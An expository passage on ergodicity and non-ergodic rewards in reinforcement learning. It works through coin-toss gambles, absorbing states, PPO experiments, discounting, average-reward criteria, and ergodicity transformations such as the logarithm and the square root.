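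Rewards can be ergodic even when the state drifts. Baumann and colleagues contrast a controller that holds the water in a tank near a set level with a robot that should cover as much distance as possible. The water level settles into a stationary distribution, while the robot's position should not. Suppose the robot advances 1 or 2 metres per step with equal probability and earns 1 per metre. The range of its possible positions keeps widening, but its rewards are independent and ergodic, with an average of 1.5 per step. The coin toss differs because its reward grows with the quantity that drifts.

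Rewards can also be ergodic when they depend on the accumulated return, and so on all earlier rewards. Suppose each reward is 0.1 × (100 − current return), plus noise of +1 or −1. The return then tends to move back toward 100 and can never stay far from it for long. The average reward along every trajectory therefore approaches 0, as does the expected reward, so the rewards are asymptotically ergodic.

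### Absorbing states

Russian roulette is the usual example of an irreversible loss. Baumann and colleagues credit it to a 1973 paper by the mathematician Donald Ornstein. If many people play one round each, with one bullet in six chambers, about one in six dies. If one person keeps playing, death is certain in the long run. The chance of surviving is 16% for 10 rounds and about 1% for 25.

The game becomes a reward process if a player earns 1 for each round survived and nothing after death. The expected reward is 5/6 in the first round, 25/36 in the second, and falls towards zero. Each trajectory contains only a finite number of 1s, so its time average is zero. The rewards are not ergodic in the strong sense, because the expected reward changes from round to round, but they satisfy the asymptotic definition.

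This conclusion is more lenient than that of the 2026 paper, in which Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states among the ways ergodicity breaks because the chain must be irreducible. Only their first theorem requires irreducibility. Their second theorem applies here because death is the only recurrent class, every other state leads to it, and it is aperiodic since it leads to itself. The danger in Russian roulette is judging the game by the average over one round, 5/6, when the average over a long run is 0.

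Two absorbing states are enough to break even asymptotic ergodicity. The lecture notes *Proof of the Ergodic Theorem (cont'd)* give the example of a random walk that stops at either end of an interval, which is non-ergodic if both ends have positive probability. If a robot starts such a walk halfway between a charger that gives a reward of 1 per step and a pit that gives none, its expected reward per step approaches one half, but its average reward over time in any single run approaches either 1 or 0.

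An absorbing state can also make the long-run average extremely sensitive to the policy. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it stays on a ledge, and can jump into a pit that has no reward and no exit. If it never jumps, its time average is 1. If it jumps with probability one in a million at each step, its time average is 0, although it usually stays on the ledge for hundreds of thousands of steps first. Lee and Ryu prove that the average reward can be discontinuous in this way only at policies that give some action zero probability. The neural networks of deep reinforcement learning often end in a *softmax* layer, which gives every action a positive probability, so they can make the jump arbitrarily rare but can't rule it out.

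Experimenters sometimes make an environment ergodic before they test an algorithm in it. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) modifies tasks from Gym, a standard collection of test environments. The agent returns to the start with a reward of 0 after any terminal state, and every transition that had probability zero receives a small positive probability, so that each state can lead to every other. These changes suit a test of whether an algorithm converges, but they make permanent failure temporary. In Russian roulette, for example, the time average would be 5/6 if a dead player could rejoin in the next round.

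### Regions that cannot reach each other

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) calls an MDP *multichain* if some policy can lead to more than one recurrent class. The process may then settle in different regions, some better than others, and the best achievable long-run average reward may depend on the starting state. Yu and Heidt give the example of a robot that descends a steep slope and cannot climb back. They regard essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions as multichain. In a *communicating* MDP, every state can be reached from every other under some policy, so an agent can always undo a mistake.

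Whether a finite MDP contains such traps depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities or on the rewards. Yu and Heidt's algorithm uses this by first separating regions where the process can stay forever from states that it eventually leaves. They also note that one trajectory may never visit all the relevant regions, so learning may require several trajectories.

Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot whose owner may deploy it in a small town or a big city. They warn that a policy with the best average over the two may be suboptimal in both. Suppose one driving style yields a reward of 10 per step in the town and 0 in the city, a second yields 0 in the town and 10 in the city, and a third yields 6 in both. If the two places are equally likely, the expected rewards per step are 5, 5 and 6. The third style has the highest expected reward, although in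 each place one of the other styles would yield 10. It is also the only one of the three with ergodic rewards, so ergodicity does not guarantee a good policy. If the robot can tell where it is, the problem disappears, because maximizing expected return then selects the first style in the town and the second in the city.

A process is *stationary* if its statistical properties do not change over time. The blog post *On an Example of Vienneau's* (2010) explains that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. Chance picks one component at the start, and the trajectory stays in it. An observer who sees only one trajectory sees what looks like an ergodic process, and cannot tell from it how the other components behave.

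The post's main example also shows that equal averages don't guarantee ergodicity in the mathematicians' sense. A random factor $Y$, drawn once at the start, multiplies a sequence of independent noise terms with mean 0. If these products are rewards, the ensemble average at every time step and the time average of every trajectory are 0, so the rewards are ergodic in the sense of Baumann and colleagues. But some trajectories fluctuate wildly forever and others hardly at all, so the process is non-ergodic by the mathematicians' definition. This difference would matter a great deal to an agent that could survive only small losses.

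### Transition rules that change

Both theorems assume fixed transition probabilities. If the rules change over time, the time average may not exist. Suppose demand for deliveries alternates between booms, in which a robot earns 1 per step, and slumps, in which it earns nothing, and each phase lasts twice as long as the one before. The average reward so far then keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds without converging.

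Other learning agents can also make a reward process non-ergodic. Suppose two robots each choose between a short and a long street every day. A robot alone on the short street gets a reward of 2, a robot alone on the long street gets 1, and both get nothing if they choose the same street. Each robot repeats its last choice if it got a reward and otherwise picks at random. Once the robots choose different streets, they stay on them forever. Each robot is equally likely to end up on either street, so its expected reward approaches 1.5, but its average reward over time in any single run approaches either 1 or 2.

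To one robot, the environment appeared to change as the other robot formed a habit. When the state includes the other robot's last choice, the rules are fixed and there are two recurrent classes. Baumann and colleagues make the related point that an environment too complex for the agent to model can appear to change even when its rules do not.

*On an Example of Vienneau's* criticises a group of economists for treating change itself as proof of non-ergodicity. It points out that non-stationarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for non-ergodicity in the mathematical sense. The town and city example shows that it isn't necessary, since a robot can follow unchanging rules and still have an average that depends on where it started.

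### Measuring the degree of non-ergodicity

There is no accepted measure yet of how non-ergodic a reinforcement learning benchmark is. Baumann and colleagues (2026) list a principled empirical measure among the open problems. Physicists have several candidates, and a common one is the *ergodicity-breaking parameter*, which *Ergodic properties of functionals of Gaussian processes* (2026) describes as a measure of how much trajectories differ from one another. It is usually the variance of the time averages across trajectories, divided by the square of their mean. For an ergodic quantity, it goes to zero as the trajectories get longer.

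A value of zero does not establish ergodicity, though. *Logarithmic Aging Diffusion from a Multiplicative Event Clock* (2026) studies a model of extremely slow diffusion in which the parameter goes to zero and the time averages of all trajectories become equal, but they still differ from the ensemble average.

The coin toss would cause the same confusion in practice. The exact parameter for its rewards eventually grows by about 18% per toss, which correctly indicates a problem. But if 100 simulated players each staked everything for 1,000 tosses, nearly all of them would lose almost all of their starting 100, for an average reward of about −0.1 per toss. An estimate of the parameter from this sample would therefore almost always be close to zero. For the +1 and −1 rewards, which are ergodic, the parameter is undefined because the mean is zero. A measure for benchmarks would have to compare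 time averages with the ensemble average itself, which is very hard to estimate from simulated runs when rewards compound.

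## When maximising expected return misleads a learning agent

In the coin toss, a player who wants the largest expected wealth should stake everything. A learning algorithm estimates expected return from a limited number of runs rather than calculating it from the rules. The runs that account for most of the mean are too rare to appear in that sample, so the strategy it learns could differ from the theoretical optimum.

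### What PPO learned in the coin toss

Baumann and colleagues (2023) tested this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. PPO repeatedly collects data with the current policy, then adjusts the policy several times, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. It ignores any benefit from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, which limits how far one batch of data can move the policy.

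The agent chose the bet fraction $F$ before each toss, and its reward was the resulting change in wealth. After the agent had trained for 100,000 episodes, or separate games, Baumann and colleagues ran its policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each, with a starting wealth of 100. The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When they ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,010.

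Baumann and colleagues argue that a few of the 100,000 training episodes produced enormous returns, so the agent learned to value risky stakes highly. A test of 100 runs is unlikely to include such a return. They note that the numbers vary between training runs, but agents trained on transformed rewards consistently did better.

We can infer roughly how much the agent staked. Staking a constant fraction $F$ gives a median of $100\,e^{1000\,g(F)}$ after 1,000 tosses, where $g(F)$ is the time-average growth rate from the earlier section. A median of 0.00025 requires $g = -0.0129$, which corresponds to $F \approx 0.69$. Sampling error in a median of 100 runs widens this estimate to about 0.66 to 0.71. At $F = 1$ the median would have been about $10^{17}$ times smaller, so PPO did not learn to stake everything. Baumann and colleagues (2026) also describe PPO's policies as less harmful than always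 staking everything.

With a constant stake of 0.69, the true mean is about $4 \times 10^{16}$, far above either sampled mean. But a constant 0.69 does not fit the second test. If those million runs also lasted 1,000 tosses, about 360 of them would each have ended with more than 48 billion, yet that was the combined final wealth of all million runs. So the stakes must have varied, either at random or with the agent's wealth. Random variation is plausible, because Schulman and colleagues had PPO draw each action from a normal distribution in continuous tasks. In an extreme case, an agent that stakes everything on a random 24% of tosses and nothing on the rest has the same median and a true mean of about 19 million. Unless the agent cut its stakes as it grew richer, both sampled means are well below the true mean.

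PPO also did badly at maximising expected return, the objective it was trained on. Always staking the Kelly fraction of 0.25 gives a true mean of about 25 million, and a million such runs would typically average more than 10 million. PPO's policy averaged 48,010. The result therefore reflects both a harmful objective and PPO's failure to maximise it, and that failure reduced the median agent's losses.

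One possible reason is how the software handles outliers. Baumann and colleagues used PPO from the Stable Baselines3 library with its default settings. In the current version, *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* rescales estimates of how much better each action was than expected, so that each batch of 64 has a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate can then be more than about 8 from the average, so a gain of a trillion can count for little more than a gain of a million.

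### Longer training episodes

Other algorithms also learn to maximise expected value when their training makes it easy to estimate. In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) let agents choose between a safe action that multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that either doubles or halves it. The risky action gives higher expected wealth when the chance of halving is below 53%, but higher long-run growth only when it is below 37%. Agents trained on one round at a time switched to the safe action near 53%, while those trained on several rounds per episode switched near 37%, although the reward signal was the same.

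Verbruggen and colleagues attribute the change to compounding, which an agent can observe only over several rounds. But the policy with the highest expected wealth is the same for one round as for twenty, so the longer episodes probably changed what the agents could estimate and left their objective the same.

In a second experiment in the paper, the agent chooses what share of its wealth to put into a bet that multiplies the stake by 3 or by 0.2, and trains for 100,000 episodes of up to 20 rounds. If winning and losing are equally likely and the agent stakes everything for 20 rounds, episodes with at least 19 wins provide 64% of the expected final wealth. Only about two in 100,000 episodes have that many wins, so the agent learns mainly from typical episodes, in which large stakes lose money. If this explanation is right, the agents moved towards the growth-optimal policy because they could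 no longer estimate the expected value accurately.

### A delivery robot that can be destroyed

The other common argument against expected return concerns permanent failure. In their 2026 paper, Baumann and colleagues describe a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowded area, where a passer-by destroys the robot on an average of one trip in 100. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected return per trip, at $0.99 \times 90 = 89.1$ points compared with 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, and then earns nothing more.

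Baumann and colleagues present this as a warning about short-term averages, and as such it is correct. They also use it to introduce the broader argument that expected return is a poor objective when rewards are non-ergodic, and the example does not support that. The standard objective is the expected *total* over a run, which includes everything the robot can no longer earn after its destruction. The robot completes its $n$th direct trip with probability $0.99^n$, so its expected total after $n$ trips is

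$$90\,(0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^n) = 8{,}910\,(1 - 0.99^{n}).$$

This never exceeds 8,910, while the safe route's total of $80n$ grows without limit.

| Trips | Expected total, direct route | Total, safe route | Chance of surviving the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 | 99% |
| 10 | 852 | 800 | 90% |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 79% |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 | 37% |
| 500 | 8,851 | 40,000 | 0.7% |

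From the 23rd trip on, the safe route has the higher expected total. But counting by trips favours the safe route, because its trips take twice as long. Over the same number of time steps, the safe route has the higher expected total only after about 1,900 steps, when a robot on that route would have made 95 trips and a surviving robot on the direct route 190.

The right choice therefore depends on how long the robot will operate. If its owner plans to retire it after 1,000 steps, the direct route has an expected total of 5,649, against 4,000 for the safe route, even though 63% of robots on the direct route don't last that long. An owner who finds that loss rate unacceptable probably cares about something the rewards leave out, such as the price of a new robot or the danger to the crowd. With a penalty of more than 910 points for destruction, the direct route would be worse on average even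 for a single trip.

### Discounting as a short horizon

Discounting can cause the same mistake even when the robot operates indefinitely. With a discount factor of $\delta$ per trip, the expected discounted return is $89.1/(1-0.99\,\delta)$ for the direct route and $80/(1-\delta)$ for the safe route. The safe route has the higher return only if $\delta$ is above about 0.92.

Most software applies the discount at each time step, and a typical value, such as the Stable Baselines3 default of 0.99, is then much too low for this task. If the robot receives its points at the end of each trip, a factor of 0.99 makes the direct route worth about 770 and the safe route about 359. The safe route is worth more only if the factor is above about 0.9992 per step. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 45% of its value at 0.9992 but only 0.004% at 0.99.

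Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe a case in which discounting is exactly right. If a task has a constant probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, whatever the agent does, the expected total reward equals the expected discounted reward. A discount factor of 0.99 per step therefore suits a robot that will operate for about 100 steps on average for reasons unrelated to its route, and the direct route is the better choice for that robot. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a constant factor may be inaccurate if the chance of ending depends on the agent's state or actions. The danger in the crowd depends on the robot's route, so it belongs in the model of the environment.

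A high enough discount factor solves the problem in any finite MDP. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove that above some threshold, every policy that maximises expected discounted reward also maximises the long-run expected average reward. Earlier results needed assumptions such as ergodicity, but this one holds even with absorbing states and regions that cannot reach each other. The robot's threshold is the 0.92 per trip calculated above. In other environments the threshold can be extremely close to 1, and the designer may not know its value.

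### Why discounting cannot fix the coin toss

The coin toss has infinitely many possible levels of wealth and unbounded rewards, so this theorem doesn't cover it. With a constant bet fraction, the expected reward on toss $t$ is

$$5F\,(1+0.05F)^{t-1}.$$

This increases with $F$ on every toss, so any positively weighted sum of these rewards does too. Staking everything therefore maximises expected return for every horizon and discount factor. Varying the stake with wealth doesn't help, because staking more always raises both the expected gain and the expected wealth available for the next toss.

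With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted return is 90.9 for staking everything and 14.1 for staking the Kelly fraction. Above a discount factor of about 0.952, the infinite discounted sum for staking everything diverges, because expected rewards grow faster than discounting shrinks them. If agents judge by expected return, a patient agent has more reason to stake everything than an impatient one.

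Most trajectories end badly under both the direct route and the full stake, but the two differ in the trajectories that do well. A surviving robot earns a constant 90 per trip, while the chance of surviving shrinks by 1% each time, so expected earnings per trip fall towards zero. In the coin toss, the wealth of the lucky players grows faster than their number shrinks, so mean wealth keeps rising.

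A small change would give the robot the same problem. Suppose its reward for a direct trip grew by 2% with every delivery, perhaps because satisfied customers brought in more business. The expected reward would start at 89.1 and grow by a factor of $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$ per trip, so it would always exceed the safe route's 80. The direct route would therefore have the higher expected total for any number of trips and any discount factor, yet a robot that always took it would eventually be destroyed with probability one. Maximising the expected total over a long run would no longer avoid this permanent loss, as it did before, because the rewards compound.

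### Average-reward learning

*Average-reward reinforcement learning* does away with the discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher trace its objective to work by Howard in 1960:

$$\rho_\pi = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

If the robot always takes the direct route, its expected total reward stays below 8,910 however long it runs, so its long-run average reward is 0. The safe route averages 80 per trip, or 4 per step. Average reward therefore favours the safe route, without requiring a discount factor.

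*EVAL* (2025), which develops an algorithm for maximising average reward, argues that discounting is often only a stand-in for maximising total reward. It uses Schwartz's 1993 "Heaven and Hell" MDP to argue that discounting can lead to disastrous outcomes. Discounted methods remain more common, and researchers sometimes combine the two approaches. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), for instance, trains agents with discounted algorithms but scores them by average reward, since the two objectives agree when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

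The long-run average is also flawed, because it ignores any reward that an agent collects in a finite time. Suppose the robot had to choose between a route with a 1% risk of destruction per trip and another with a 50% risk, each giving a reward of 90 for a completed trip. Both would have a long-run average of 0, although their expected totals are 8,910 and 90. *Blackwell optimality* avoids this problem by requiring a policy to be optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Here, it selects the route with the 1% risk.

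Average-reward learning does not solve the problem of non-ergodicity, although its formula closely resembles a time average. Baumann and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that the formula takes an expectation before time goes to infinity. In the coin toss, this removes the randomness that ruins individual players, so the paper concludes that a full stake would still be optimal under this criterion.

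Strictly speaking, the limit doesn't rank the stakes at all. The expected average reward over $T$ tosses is

$$\frac{100\,\big[(1+0.05F)^{T}-1\big]}{T},$$

which goes to infinity for every $F$ above zero. At any finite horizon it is largest for $F=1$, so an algorithm that estimated it accurately from long runs would still favour the full stake.

Reversing the order, so that time goes to infinity first, gives a different answer. Along a single trajectory with $F$ above 0.5, wealth falls towards zero, so the average reward also goes to zero. With $F$ between 0 and 0.5, wealth grows exponentially and the average reward goes to infinity. This rules out the ruinous stakes but does not separate a stake of 0.25 from one of 0.1, since the average reward goes to infinity for both. Separating them requires comparing growth rates, which means measuring wealth on a logarithmic scale.

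The order of the limits also matters for growth rates. The average wealth of any fixed number of players eventually grows only as fast as that of a single player. Peters and Klein (2012) describe this effect in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*. The growth rate of the average over $N$ trajectories up to time $T$ approaches that of the expected value if $N$ goes to infinity first, and that of a single trajectory if $T$ does.

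If rewards are bounded and every trajectory has a time average, the expected value of those time averages equals the limit of the expected average reward, even if the rewards are non-ergodic. Swapping the order of the expectation and the time limit therefore changes the result only if rewards are unbounded. Baumann and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that the order makes no difference for ergodic rewards but does for non-ergodic ones, a claim that needs this qualification for bounded rewards.

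### Where the fault lies

Even when rewards are bounded, individual agents can have very different long-run results. Suppose an agent must choose once between a machine that gives a reward of 5 per step forever and another that has an even chance of giving 12 per step forever or nothing forever. The second machine has an expected reward of 6 per step, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses it over any horizon. Half of the agents that do so get nothing, however long they run and however much data they collect. The time average doesn't settle the choice either, because on the second machine it is 12 or 0 depending on chance, so the choice depends on how much risk to accept.

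Too little data causes a different kind of error. A robot has a 61% chance of surviving 50 direct trips in training. If it does, the direct route appears to yield 90 per trip with no danger, and neither a longer horizon nor a higher discount factor will make the robot avoid it. The robot needs either more experience or information from its designer about the risk.

Maximising expected return is sound over a long run if rewards are bounded and, under each policy, almost every trajectory has the same time-average reward. The policy with the highest expected average reward is then also the best in the long run for almost every individual agent. If an agent in such an environment takes ruinous risks, the likely causes are a horizon shorter than its working life, a discount factor that is too low, too few failures in its training data, or rewards that omit part of the damage.

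When returns compound and a shrinking share of trajectories drives the growth of the mean, the expected-return objective itself misleads an agent whose goal is a good long-run result on its own trajectory. A longer horizon then widens the gap between the mean and the typical trajectory, and more data brings the agent closer to the policy that ruins it. In the coin toss, an algorithm that maximised expected return better than PPO did would stake more on each toss, and its median player would end up with less.

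## What an ergodicity transformation is and when one exists

In the coin toss, a logarithmic scale turns compounding into steady growth, so it can be used to rank bet fractions that the average reward cannot. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) work out which scale does the same for other kinds of random growth, and when no such scale exists. With the right scale, an agent can maximise an expected value, as standard algorithms do, and still choose what grows fastest along a single trajectory.

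### Growth on a suitable scale

If the return, or wealth, $x$ goes from 100 to 105, 110 and 115, it grows linearly, and $\Delta x/\Delta t$ is 5 at every step. If $x$ goes from 100 to 105, 110.25 and 115.76, the differences keep rising, but $\ln x$ rises by 0.0488 every time, so $\Delta \ln x/\Delta t$ is the natural measure of exponential growth. The sequence 100, 121, 144, 169 has neither constant differences nor constant ratios, but its square roots, 10, 11, 12 and 13, rise by 1 each time.

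In all three cases some increasing function $v(x)$ rises by the same amount at every step, and the growth rate is

$$g = \frac{\Delta v(x)}{\Delta t}.$$

When growth is random, no function can make every step equal, so we can only require that the changes in $v$ average to the same value on every long trajectory.

Given two random processes, Peters and Adamou prefer the one that is ahead after a long enough time, with a probability as close to one as we like. We can't identify it by comparing the long-run averages of $\Delta x$ if both processes are favourable compounding gambles, since both averages are infinite. But because $v$ is increasing, the process that is ahead in $x$ is also ahead in $v(x)$, so we can compare the two on any scale where the averages are finite.

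### The two conditions

An ergodicity transformation has to meet two conditions. The long-run growth rate

$$\bar g = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{v(x(t)) - v(x(0))}{t}$$

must exist, and it must equal the expected rate $\mathbb{E}[\Delta v]/\Delta t$.

Suppose $v$ meets both conditions for processes A and B, and the expected change in $v$ is 0.006 per step for A and 0.004 for B. After $t$ steps, A leads by about $0.002\,t$ in $v$. Fluctuations can outweigh this lead at first, but they shrink to zero when divided by $t$, so with probability one A eventually gets ahead in both $v$ and wealth and stays ahead. Maximising the expected change in $v$ therefore selects the process with the fastest long-run growth.

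"Eventually" can take a long time. A player who stakes the Kelly fraction in the coin toss gains an expected 0.0062 per toss in log wealth, with a standard deviation of 0.112. It takes about 320 tosses for the expected total gain to equal one standard deviation of that total. Peters and Adamou accept that their criterion describes decisions poorly over periods so short that noise dominates a typical trajectory.

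The argument also requires a single function $v$ that works for every option. The logarithm works for every bet fraction in the coin toss, but other choices mix different kinds of growth. Suppose an agent with a wealth of 100 must choose permanently between a fixed gain of 5 per step and growth of 1% per step. Over the first step, the fixed gain raises $\ln x$ by 0.049 and the 1% growth raises it by 0.010. Yet the 1% growth leaves the agent richer from step 269 onwards. On the logarithmic scale, growth from fixed gains slows as wealth rises, so the change over one step doesn't show which option yields more wealth in the long run.

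To use a transformation in reinforcement learning, a designer replaces each reward with the change in $v$ at that step. These new rewards add up to $v(R(T)) - v(R(0))$, so an ordinary algorithm that maximises their expected sum also maximises the expected value of $v$ at the end of the run. In the coin toss with a constant bet fraction, the expected change in log wealth is the same on every toss, so the best fraction is 0.25 for every horizon and discount factor, instead of 1, as with the original rewards.

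Baumann and colleagues tried this in their 2023 paper by training PPO on changes in log wealth. Over 100 test runs of 1,000 tosses, median final wealth was 5,645 and the mean was 15,883, whereas the median agent trained on the original rewards lost nearly everything. The optimal strategy, always staking the Kelly fraction, would give a median of about 49,800. Staking a constant 10% of wealth would give a median of about 5,400 and a mean of about 14,700. Both are close to the agent's results, which suggests that it staked less than half the Kelly fraction. In some other training runs, the agents got stuck staking nothing.

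### Independent steps are enough, but not necessary

According to Peters and Adamou, both conditions are guaranteed if successive changes in $v$ are independent and their distribution stays the same over time. The law of large numbers then makes the average change along one trajectory converge to the expected change, provided the expected change is finite. Mathematicians call a process with such increments a *Lévy process*.

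*Brownian motion with drift*, a steady trend plus normally distributed noise, is the only Lévy process with continuous paths. Peters and Adamou restrict their analysis to this case, which lets them derive $v$ with ordinary calculus and one extra rule. The coin toss falls outside this case. The logarithm of a full-stake player's wealth jumps by +0.405 or −0.511 on each toss, so its path isn't continuous and its steps aren't normally distributed. The law of large numbers still applies because the steps are independent and have a fixed distribution.

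The two conditions don't even require independence. The first theorem in the 2026 paper by Baumann and colleagues allows rewards to depend on each other, and it also applies to changes in $v$. Suppose wealth $x$ grows by 20% per step in good times and shrinks by 10% in bad times, and each step has a 90% chance of being like the last, so good and bad spells last ten steps on average. If the process is equally likely to start in either, the expected change in $\ln x$ is $\tfrac12 \ln(1.2 \times 0.9) \approx 0.038$ at every step, and almost every trajectory grows at that rate in the long run.

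Baumann and colleagues (2023) cite Peters and Adamou as saying that the increments need to be stationary and independent. Peters and Adamou call this property sufficient, which is a less strict condition. A designer who followed the stricter version would reject the logarithm in the example with good and bad spells, even though it works there.

### Deriving the transformation from the noise

To find $v$, Peters and Adamou start from a general model of random growth in continuous time:

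$$dx = a(x)\,dt + b(x)\,dW .$$

The term $dW$ is a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and variance $dt$, independent of everything before it. Over a short time $dt$, the return therefore changes by $a(x)\,dt$ on average, with a random deviation of typical size $b(x)\sqrt{dt}$. We call $a$ the *drift* and $b$ the *noise*, and both may depend on the current $x$.

The extra rule is *Itô's lemma*, which gives the drift and noise of $v(x)$. In ordinary calculus, a small change in $x$ changes $v$ by the slope of $v$ times that change. With noise, the curvature of $v$ matters too, because ups and downs of equal size no longer cancel. For example, a 10% rise adds 0.0953 to $\ln x$ and a 10% fall subtracts 0.1054. If the two are equally likely, $x$ has no drift but $\ln x$ loses 0.005 per step on average, which is half the square of 0.1. In general, the lemma adds half the curvature of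 $v$ times the variance of the noise:

$$dv = \Big(a\,v' + \tfrac12\, b^2\, v''\Big)dt + b\,v'\,dW .$$

For $v$ to follow a Brownian motion with drift, the bracket must equal a constant $\alpha$, and $b\,v'$ must equal a constant $\beta$. The requirement on the noise gives the transformation at once:

$$v'(x) = \frac{\beta}{b(x)} .$$

Where the noise is large, $v$ has a shallow slope, so a big swing in $x$ becomes an average-sized swing in $v$. Integrating the slope gives $v$ up to a constant, which has no effect because only changes in $v$ matter. $\beta$ only sets the unit of $v$.

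The drift still has to fit. Differentiating $v'$ gives $v'' = -\beta\, b'/b^2$. Inserting both into the bracket gives $\alpha = \beta a/b - \beta b'/2$, which rearranges to the *consistency condition*

$$a(x) = b(x)\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + \frac{b'(x)}{2}\right).$$

The noise therefore determines the transformation, but the transformation only works if the drift satisfies the condition. Anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can check this before calculating $v$. A reinforcement learning agent seldom knows either function, so it would have to estimate the transformation from data, as the next section describes.

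### Additive growth, compounding and Cramer's square root

Three kinds of noise lead to familiar functions. In each row, the unit of $v$ makes the formula as simple as possible.

| Noise $b(x)$ | Transformation $v(x)$ | Drift that satisfies the condition | Growth without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, the same at every level | $x$ | $\alpha$ | linear |
| $\beta x$, proportional to $x$ | $\ln x$ | $(\alpha + \beta^2/2)\,x$ | exponential |
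| $2\beta\sqrt{x}$, proportional to the square root | $\sqrt{x}$ | $2\alpha\sqrt{x} + \beta^2$ | quadratic, for large $x$ |

Wealth needs no transformation when its drift and noise are both constant. This is the continuous version of a gamble for fixed sums, in which wealth rises at the same average rate however much the gambler has.

If both drift and noise are proportional to $x$, the process is *geometric Brownian motion*, the standard model of compounding growth:

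$$dx = m\,x\,dt + s\,x\,dW .$$

The number $m$ is the growth rate of the mean, and $s$, the volatility, measures the size of the fluctuations. The transformation is $\ln x$. The consistency condition holds for any $m$, with $\alpha = m - s^2/2$. Firouzi and Jelodari Mamaghani (2022) use the explicit solution

$$x(t) = x(0)\,\exp\!\Big(\big(m - \tfrac{s^2}{2}\big)t + s\,W(t)\Big),$$

in which $W(t)$ is the accumulated noise. Divided by $t$, the noise vanishes in the long run, so almost every trajectory grows at the rate $m - s^2/2$ while the mean grows at the rate $m$. With $m = 0.05$ and $s^2 = 0.2$, a single trajectory shrinks at a rate of 0.05. After 100 units of time, the mean is 148 times the starting value and the median is less than a hundredth of it.

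These numbers resemble the coin toss because the gain on a full stake in that game has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 45%. With those values, the formula gives a growth rate of $0.05 - 0.2025/2 = -0.051$ per toss, close to the exact −0.053. When the stake can be smaller, the same formula gives a best bet fraction of 0.247, almost exactly the Kelly fraction.

The gap of $s^2/2$ depends only on the noise. *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) applies this to a proportional tax on wealth, which lowers $m$ but does not change $s$. If $m$ is 5% and $s$ is 20%, the mean grows at 5% and a single trajectory at 3%. A 1% tax reduces these rates to 4% and 2%, but the gap stays at 2 percentage points.

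Noise proportional to $\sqrt{x}$ arises when $x$ is the sum of many parts that fluctuate independently, such as a population whose members reproduce and die separately. A population four times as large has fluctuations twice as large. Peters and Adamou point to similar equations in finance and in the physics of systems with absorbing states. The square root grows more slowly than $x$ and faster than $\ln x$. The corresponding drift has a constant part and a part that increases with $x$.

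Gabriel Cramer proposed the square root in a 1728 letter to Nicolas Bernoulli. Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in a 1738 paper that quotes part of Cramer's letter. Both functions entered economics as *utility functions*, which represent how much a person values an amount of money. Peters and Adamou reinterpret them as ergodicity transformations for particular kinds of growth. A later section covers the separate question of whether people or machines should maximise that growth.

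A Brownian motion can take any value, and so can $\ln x$, but Cramer's function, $\sqrt{x}$, can't go below zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the probability that the process ever reaches zero is $\exp(-2\alpha\sqrt{x(0)}/\beta^2)$, which is 0.03% for $x(0) = 100$ and 45% for $x(0) = 1$. If zero is an absorbing state, trajectories that reach it have a growth rate of 0 and all others have a growth rate of 0.1, so the two conditions hold only if the probability of ruin is negligible. Peters and Adamou have a similar boundary in another example and calculate the distribution of wealth only for trajectories that have not yet reached it.

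The rules of a single gamble don't determine which row of the table applies. The first coin toss is the same whether later stakes are fixed sums or shares of wealth, but the transformation is $x$ for fixed sums and $\ln x$ for shares. The two sides of a bet can also face different dynamics. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* gives the example of a gambler who always stakes the same share of wealth at roulette. The gambler's wealth compounds, but the stakes are not a fixed share of the casino's wealth.

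### When the drift does not fit

Now combine a constant drift with proportional noise. Suppose an agent receives a steady income of 10 per unit of time, and its wealth fluctuates with a volatility of 20%:

$$dx = 10\,dt + 0.2\,x\,dW .$$

The noise is proportional to $x$, so the only candidate is the logarithm. But the consistency condition then requires a drift proportional to $x$, and this one is constant. By Itô's lemma, the drift of $\ln x$ is

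$$\frac{10}{x} - 0.02 ,$$

which is 0.08 at a wealth of 100, zero at 500 and −0.01 at 1,000. The logarithm rises when wealth is low and falls when it is high, so it doesn't grow steadily.

The original scale doesn't help either. Mean wealth rises by 10 per unit of time forever, because the noise averages out across trajectories, but the distribution of wealth converges to a stationary one. An agent that starts with 100 has an expected wealth of 10,100 after 1,000 units of time, yet half of such agents have less than about 720, which is also the stationary median. *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* attributes the distribution's very long upper tail to the same combination of compounding luck for a few and an additive income that pulls everyone else back up.

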